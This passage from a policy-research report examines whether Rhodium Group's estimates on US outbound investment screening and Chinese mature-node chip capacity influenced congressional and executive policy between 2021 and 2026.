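Congress dropped the NCCDA from the CHIPS and Science Act, the semiconductor law it passed in July 2022. Two days before the September hearing, the sponsors wrote to President Biden asking him to act on his own authority. They said in the letter, published by Senator Casey (2022), that they were revising the bill with input from "stakeholders and your Administration". That December, Congress told the Treasury and Commerce departments to report on what an outbound program would involve.

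Biden signed an executive order on August 9, 2023, and the Treasury put out an outline of possible rules the same day. The approach differed from the NCCDA in almost every respect:

| | NCCDA, 2021 text | Executive order and Treasury outline, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Losing critical production and supply chains | Helping China develop military and surveillance technology |
| Scope | Four areas, with eleven industries to examine | Chips, quantum technology and artificial intelligence (AI) |
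| Countries | Foreign adversaries and non-market economies | China, including Hong Kong and Macao |
| In charge | Committee led by the US Trade Representative | Treasury |
| Method | Review of each deal | Ban on some deals, notice of others |

Under the outline, an American could not invest in a Chinese company making the most advanced chips, but could invest in one making simpler chips after notifying the Treasury. Most publicly traded shares and funds were exempt. Nobody would review deals one by one, so an estimate of how many deals a committee might have to review was no longer very relevant to the policy.

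Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* (2023), a note to clients dated two days after the order, described the order as narrower than the earlier bills. Two of its three authors, Thilo Hanemann and Charlie Vest, had worked on the 43 percent study, but the note did not mention the estimate. It focused more on what the new definitions might cover, such as investments in China by a European company with an American subsidiary.

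The note also reported that American FDI in China was $8.2 billion in 2022, the lowest in 20 years, and that venture capital had fallen from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion. The 2022 study had put venture capital at $20 billion in 2018, and the note did not explain the change. As with FIRRMA, the government was restricting investment that had shrunk before the rules were introduced.

### What other data showed

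Bauerle Danzman again addressed the scale of American investment in China in her May 2024 *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. For investment other than greenfield projects, she used PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals. It showed American investment in China peaking in 2018 and falling by 70 percent between 2021 and 2023. In the technologies named in the order, the sums were small, and almost all of the money was venture capital for chip companies. All the other technologies together received about $700 million in 2020.

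Her evidence shows the most serious gap in the 43 percent estimate. The eventual policy was aimed largely at venture capital in a few technologies, while Rhodium had counted factories and acquisitions across the whole economy. Rhodium had venture capital data but hadn't used them for this calculation.

PitchBook also misses unreported deals, because it gathers its data from filings, news articles and press releases. Bauerle Danzman wrote that "we simply do not know the full universe" of American investments in China, and she valued the order's notification requirement mainly as a way to find out. She thought the problem was small based on the available evidence, though even small investments could matter if they brought expertise to an important Chinese company.

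She took one figure from Rhodium, $8.69 billion for American greenfield investment in 2020. Rhodium's 2023 note gives $8.7 billion for all American FDI in China that year, including acquisitions, so she seems to have mislabeled the total.

### Congress writes the rules into law

The Treasury's final rule took effect in January 2025. President Trump ordered a review of the program soon after taking office. By November, senators were asking Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the outcome of that review, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

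Cornyn had given up on the broad approach. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2024), he said he did not care if Americans built another Starbucks in China, only if they were funding technology that its military could use. He cited the Commission's finding that more than 90 percent of American investment in the sectors at issue went to semiconductors. This was close to what Bauerle Danzman had told the Commission that spring. The bill he introduced in March 2025 was identical, except for its name, to one that the House had nearly passed the previous December, as Fortnam (2025) reported in *Cornyn offers House-crafted outbound investment bill with bipartisan support*.

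The Senate added the measure to its defense bill in October 2025, and Trump signed the final version that December as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The law provides for both bans and notification, and it covers countries besides China, such as Russia and Iran, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Measures Signed into Law* (2025). Capitol Releases reported that the Senate's version also covered hypersonics, the technology of very fast missiles and aircraft. Rhodium had predicted in 2023 that the scope would grow, though its examples were biotechnology, advanced sensors and large batteries.

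### Why the scope narrowed

Rhodium had asked for a more targeted policy, and the government adopted one, but the administration was already considering a similar approach before the estimate appeared. In July 2021 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that officials were looking at investments that could "circumvent the spirit of export controls". A policy meant to support export controls was always likely to focus on advanced technology and had little reason to cover car parts.

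That can't be the whole explanation, because Casey said in 2022 that Sullivan and two cabinet members had publicly supported the revised NCCDA. The administration was apparently willing to accept a broad law if Congress passed one. Business opposition was probably the main reason Congress didn't, as it had been in 2018. The sponsors credited companies and the administration with helping them revise the text.

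Once the decision moved to the White House, there were good arguments for leaving supply chains out. As Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease had pointed out, blocking a company from building in China does not make it profitable to build in the United States. Subsidies such as those in the CHIPS and Science Act address that problem more directly. Allies were also easier to persuade about military technology than about American factory jobs. In its 2023 note, Rhodium mentioned tense talks with other governments and a struggle with Congress over the scope of screening.

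Rhodium had access to this debate, at least through the study and an online event that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held on the day of publication. None of the firm's seven known appearances before Congress and the Commission was devoted to outbound screening. Journalists cited the 43 percent estimate, and experts cited the study for other points. The eventual policy had much in common with the firm's advice, but the Chamber, Feddo, Strayer and Bauerle Danzman had also asked for a narrow scope. Nothing in the public record shows that the estimate had an effect. That judgment could change if a staff member said they had cut chemicals or car parts from a draft after reading the study, but none has come forward.

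## Chip forecasts and the debate over export controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful computing chips and of the equipment for making advanced ones. Most of the chip industry stayed outside the rules. Manufacturers label each generation of their production process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The controls on logic chips, which do the computing, covered those made at 14 or 16 nanometers and below. Mature-node chips, usually those made at 28 nanometers or above, go into cars, medical devices and fighter jets. They accounted for 88 percent of the chips sold in 2023 and 40 percent of the value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

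Chinese companies could still buy equipment to make older, mature-node chips, and they were building factories quickly. The pandemic chip shortage had delayed car production, so officials in Washington had reason to worry about relying on China for these chips.

### How Rhodium built its forecast

Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, an April 2023 study, set out how much of the world's mature-node chipmaking capacity China had and might soon have. The firm wrote it with two researchers from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank.

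Rhodium's best-known chip figures cover only foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. They leave out manufacturers like Texas Instruments, which make their own chips in their own factories and hold most American mature-node capacity. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring where a company without a factory can get its chips made, because it can't use their capacity, but it makes the United States look like a much weaker producer than it is.

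The forecasts of each country's share drew on a database of chip factories kept by SEMI, an industry association. They covered factories already running and those that companies had announced by March 2023, but excluded memory chips. They assumed that companies would build everything they had announced. The edition for clients, by Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues (2023), includes the further caution that SEMI listed only the most advanced process in each factory, so a plant making 20-, 45- and 90-nanometer chips might count entirely as a 20-nanometer plant.

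The paper's summary says that 80 percent of foundry capacity at 20 to 45 nanometers "is located in China and Taiwan", but a later passage describes this as something that could happen in three to five years. The paper puts China and Taiwan at around 60 percent of all capacity, including that of companies that make their own chips, such as Texas Instruments, with 27 percent in China alone. The client edition's chart also counts planned factories, yet still gives the two only about 61 percent. The difference between 60 and 80 percent therefore seems to come mainly from leaving out companies that make their own chips, and much less from Chinese construction. Taiwan, an American partner, would have 39 of the 80 percentage points.

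The paper estimated that China had about 30 percent of all capacity at 50 to 180 nanometers in 2023 and would have 35 percent within five years. (The totals in the chart give closer to 33 percent.) It also said that China could control around 46 percent of foundry capacity in this range "within a decade."

The study does not explain how it projected ten years ahead from announcements covering about five, and it may not have done so. Elsewhere in the study, China and Taiwan together have about 70 percent of this foundry capacity, and Taiwan has 24 percent once its planned expansions are finished. That leaves 46 percent for China, the same figure as the ten-year forecast. If the forecast was calculated this way, it is China's share once the announced factories open, and the ten years are just a generous allowance for building them.

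### How the forecast compares with other figures

Other forecasters, including the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce and International Data Corporation (IDC), also expected China's share to grow, but by different amounts. TrendForce published its forecast in *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023), and the Congressional Research Service reproduced IDC's 2024 projection.

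| Forecast | What it covers | Starting share | Projected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, April 2023 | All capacity, 50 to 180 nm | 30% in 2023 | 35% within five years |
| Rhodium Group, April 2023 | Foundry capacity, 50 to 180 nm | Not given | 46% within a decade |
| TrendForce, October 2023 | Mature-node capacity | 29% in 2023 | 33% by 2027 |
| IDC, 2024 | Mature-node capacity | Not given | Over 38% by 2030 |

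Estimates of China's starting share largely agreed. The Federal Reserve (2025), using some of the same SEMI data, also put China at about 30 percent of mature-node capacity in 2023. But TrendForce put Taiwan's share that year at 49 percent, far above Taiwan's share of all factories in Rhodium's charts, which suggests that TrendForce was mainly counting foundries. If so, its forecast for China should be compared with Rhodium's 46 percent, and was much lower. TrendForce soon raised its forecast to 39 percent by 2027.

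Figures for 2025 and 2026 do not show whose forecast was closer. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still using a TrendForce estimate for 2024, which had China making 34 percent of the world's mature-node chips. SEMI projected that China would have 30 percent of capacity for all kinds of chips at the end of 2025. Stewart (2025) gave the SEMI figure to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *Dominance by Design*. Sarah Stewart runs Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank that has studied the same factories as Rhodium.

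China's share has clearly grown, as Rhodium expected. It would have to rise another 12 points from TrendForce's 2024 figure to reach 46 percent by 2033, but IDC's projection implies a rise of just over four points by 2030.

### The Select Committee's letter

On January 5, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative. They warned that China was on track to "flood" American and world markets with mature-node chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024).

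The letter cited two Rhodium figures and altered both. Rhodium had projected that China and Taiwan could have close to 80 percent of foundry capacity at 20 to 45 nanometers. The letter changed this to 80 percent of "global production", which includes manufacturers that Rhodium had excluded from its figure. It also rounded 46 percent up to "around 50%".

The 80 percent figure was an odd one to use against China, since about half of it was Taiwan's. Rhodium had pointed out that a crisis over Taiwan could cut off those chips. But factories in Taiwan don't help Beijing undercut American companies or withhold supplies in peacetime.

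Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi could have made the same case without Rhodium's study, which was the source for one of their letter's nine footnotes. Two others cited Silverado, which had counted 22 new or expanded Chinese factories for large wafers planned between 2022 and 2026, compared with ten in North America. The rest cited news reports, the Commerce Department and another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

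They asked whether the government had enough authority to impose "component tariffs", which would tax a Chinese chip even when it arrived inside another product. They also asked how Washington could work with its trading partners, but they did not ask for new export controls.

### The four arguments in "Thin Ice"

Rhodium returned to the subject on May 7, 2024, with *Thin Ice*, in which Goujon, Kleinhans and Gormley (2024) divided the case against Chinese mature-node chips into four "theories of harm." They examined the evidence for each and were more cautious than the lawmakers.

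The argument about unfair competition is that subsidized Chinese factories will flood the market and drive out their competitors. China had 55 percent of the world's planned expansion in mature-node chips, and the state had put more than $150 billion into the industry over a decade. Chinese foundries were also investing far more relative to their sales than foreign ones, though the authors thought this unsurprising in a young industry. A trade publication reported that Chinese foundries were winning customers with lower prices, and that foreign rivals had cut their own prices by 10 to 30 percent in response.

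But the authors found no "smoking gun" of overcapacity. If China had built too many factories, many should have been partly idle, but the leading Chinese foundries were using about as much of their capacity as the global average. They also thought some products were much more exposed than others. A carmaker can replace a simple power chip fairly easily, but replacing a microcontroller, a small programmable computer on a chip, means reworking the software and electronics around it.

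Import substitution means that Chinese buyers replace foreign chips with Chinese ones, so foreign suppliers lose sales in China first and perhaps elsewhere later. Chinese companies' shares of their home market for power and analog chips were still small but growing quickly. Their share rose from about 6 percent in 2015 to 23 percent in 2021 for power chips, and from about 6 percent in 2016 to 14 percent in 2022 for analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature.

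This evidence partly undercuts the fear that Chinese chips will flood the world market, because chips that replace imports in China are not exported. Ebrahimi (2024), in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, argued that China was "decoupling from, not flooding" the world market, though Western chipmakers would still feel the effects. CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China* also questioned whether Chinese companies could easily flood the market. Goujon and her co-authors allowed for either outcome. If China's own demand kept growing, it could absorb the new chips, but a long economic slowdown would increase the pressure to export them.

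The worry about coercive leverage is that Beijing could threaten to cut off essential chips in a crisis. The best evidence offered for this came from other products. In August 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Its shipments to most countries later began to recover, but those to the United States and the Netherlands stayed at zero, and those to Japan remained low. These three countries led the controls on advanced chips. The case shows that Beijing will use export restrictions as leverage, but this would be harder to do with chips while China still imports so many of them.

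The cybersecurity argument is that someone could tamper with a chip during design or manufacture. The authors cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had hidden in American power, water and telecom networks, in some cases for five years. But the hackers got in by means such as stolen passwords, not through doctored chips, and the authors acknowledged that non-Chinese components can also be vulnerable. They suspected officials might turn to cybersecurity rules because these are quicker to impose than trade measures.

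### Why export controls fit badly

Goujon and her co-authors called export controls "a messier option" for mature-node chips. Washington was already struggling to get its partners to enforce limits on equipment for advanced chips, and much of that equipment also makes mature-node chips. Extending the controls risked making them "even leakier". Export controls can also slow a Chinese factory by restricting what it can buy, but they do not stop an American company from buying its chips.

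The authors called it "an open question" whether allies would cooperate on mature-node chips. G7 leaders agreed that they depended too much on China, but Germany and the Netherlands were resisting further controls. European chip companies had their own reasons to object. STMicroelectronics, for example, had announced a joint venture in China in 2023.

*Thin Ice* described trade sanctions as the most likely response, which was close to what Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had requested four months earlier. But the paper mostly predicted what Washington would do rather than recommending what it should do. Both the paper and the lawmakers also saw a weakness in ordinary tariffs, because most Chinese chips entered the country inside finished goods and escaped the existing 25 percent duty.

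Congress continued to consider export controls. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service highlighted a bill that would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

### The Commerce survey and the trade case

On December 21, 2023, two weeks before the Select Committee's letter, the Commerce Department announced a survey of companies that use mature-node chips, so the letter cannot have prompted the survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the results a year later in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*.

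The bureau, which runs export controls, collected answers from 97 companies with combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion. Forty-four percent could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China. The bureau estimated that about two-thirds of products, measured by revenue, contained or probably contained at least one. But these chips made up only 2.8 percent of the chips in those products, and 1.3 percent by value. A car might contain 1,700 chips, with fewer than 50 from Chinese foundries.

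These shares suggest much less present dependence than a 46 or 80 percent share of foundry capacity would, but they do not refute the forecast, which was about future supply. The survey gave some support to the worry about prices. Where companies could compare the cost, Chinese foundries were cheaper for 72 percent of wafers, and their median price was 10 percent lower.

The bureau cited *Thin Ice* twice but not the 2023 forecast. One footnote referred readers to the paper for background on a coming ban on Chinese chips in government purchases. The other supported a statement that China's capacity for 20- to 40-nanometer chips would more than triple. The bureau noted that this projection relied on factories announced by December 2023, the kind of caveat that Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had left out. It also wrote, without giving a source, that China would account for almost half of new mature-node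 capacity over three to five years. Rhodium had published a similar estimate in 2023.

The trade case came under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce and respond with tariffs, without a vote in Congress. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation; Hearing; and Request for Public Comments* (2024), dated December 23, projected that China would have about half the world's capacity for mature-node logic chips by 2029. The notice gave no source for this projection and did not mention Rhodium.

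USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* (2025) records the hearing on March 11, 2025, where witnesses argued over the case. John Moolenaar, by then chair of the Select Committee, asked for tariffs on Chinese chips inside finished products. He told officials, again without naming a source, that China would control 60 percent of capacity by 2030. His committee had used Rhodium's lower figure a year earlier. Gabriel Delsol, of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied in effect that American products contained very few Chinese-made chips. Stewart testified for Silverado. The transcript's index has no entry for Rhodium.

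The case ended on December 23, 2025, with USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025). Officials found that China's practices were unreasonable and harmed American commerce, but they set the new tariff at zero until June 23, 2027, and promised to announce the later rate at least 30 days before that date. The existing tariff on Chinese chips, by then 50 percent, stayed in place. The new tariff applies to chips, wafers and related parts, not to the goods that contain them, so the lawmakers did not get the component tariffs they wanted.

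### Advanced AI chips

The dispute over advanced AI chips was about how powerful a chip American companies should be allowed to sell to China and whether Chinese buyers could get around the limits. In August 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on terms that would give the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Some members of Congress objected.

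Rhodium had written about these limits in 2023. The October 2022 rules set one threshold at a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A Chinese chip for self-driving cars performed 128 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 1,024. Rhodium concluded that Chinese designers of car and phone chips had plenty of room below the limit, though Washington could lower it at any time.

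The firm was less successful in judging what Chinese factories could make. *Thin Ice* says the firm had foreseen that Chinese companies would use older equipment to make advanced phone processors, as the foundry SMIC did for Huawei at 7 nanometers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, which said that Chinese phone makers "cannot escape their heavy dependence on foreign foundries" for leading-edge chips.

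Rhodium seems to have played little part in the congressional debate on AI chips. None of its seven known appearances was devoted to chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) does not name the firm in its account of the controls and the ways around them. That account covers the Commerce Department's rules and enforcement cases, including the guilty plea of Cadence, an American company that sold chip-design software to a Chinese military university. It also covers the technical changes Nvidia made to keep its chips under the limits.

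Congress had many other sources on mature-node chips, too. Stewart's 2025 testimony drew on Silverado's own studies, SEMI, the OECD, a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the Commerce survey. The Congressional Research Service took its figures on Chinese capacity from the research firms TrendForce, IDC and IC Insights.

### Citation without a clear effect

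Policymakers cited Rhodium's chip research once in a letter to two cabinet members and twice in a Commerce Department report. The US government also turned to Section 301, as the firm had predicted, but lawmakers had asked for trade measures before *Thin Ice* appeared.

The public record does not show that Rhodium's work changed policy. Its capacity figures came from a SEMI database that other researchers also used, and Silverado had published a similar warning before the Select Committee wrote its letter. Without Rhodium, the letter would have lacked only two percentages, one of which the lawmakers misdescribed. The case for an effect would be stronger if USTR's unsourced projection came from Rhodium, though the effect would be on an investigation that had produced a tariff of zero.
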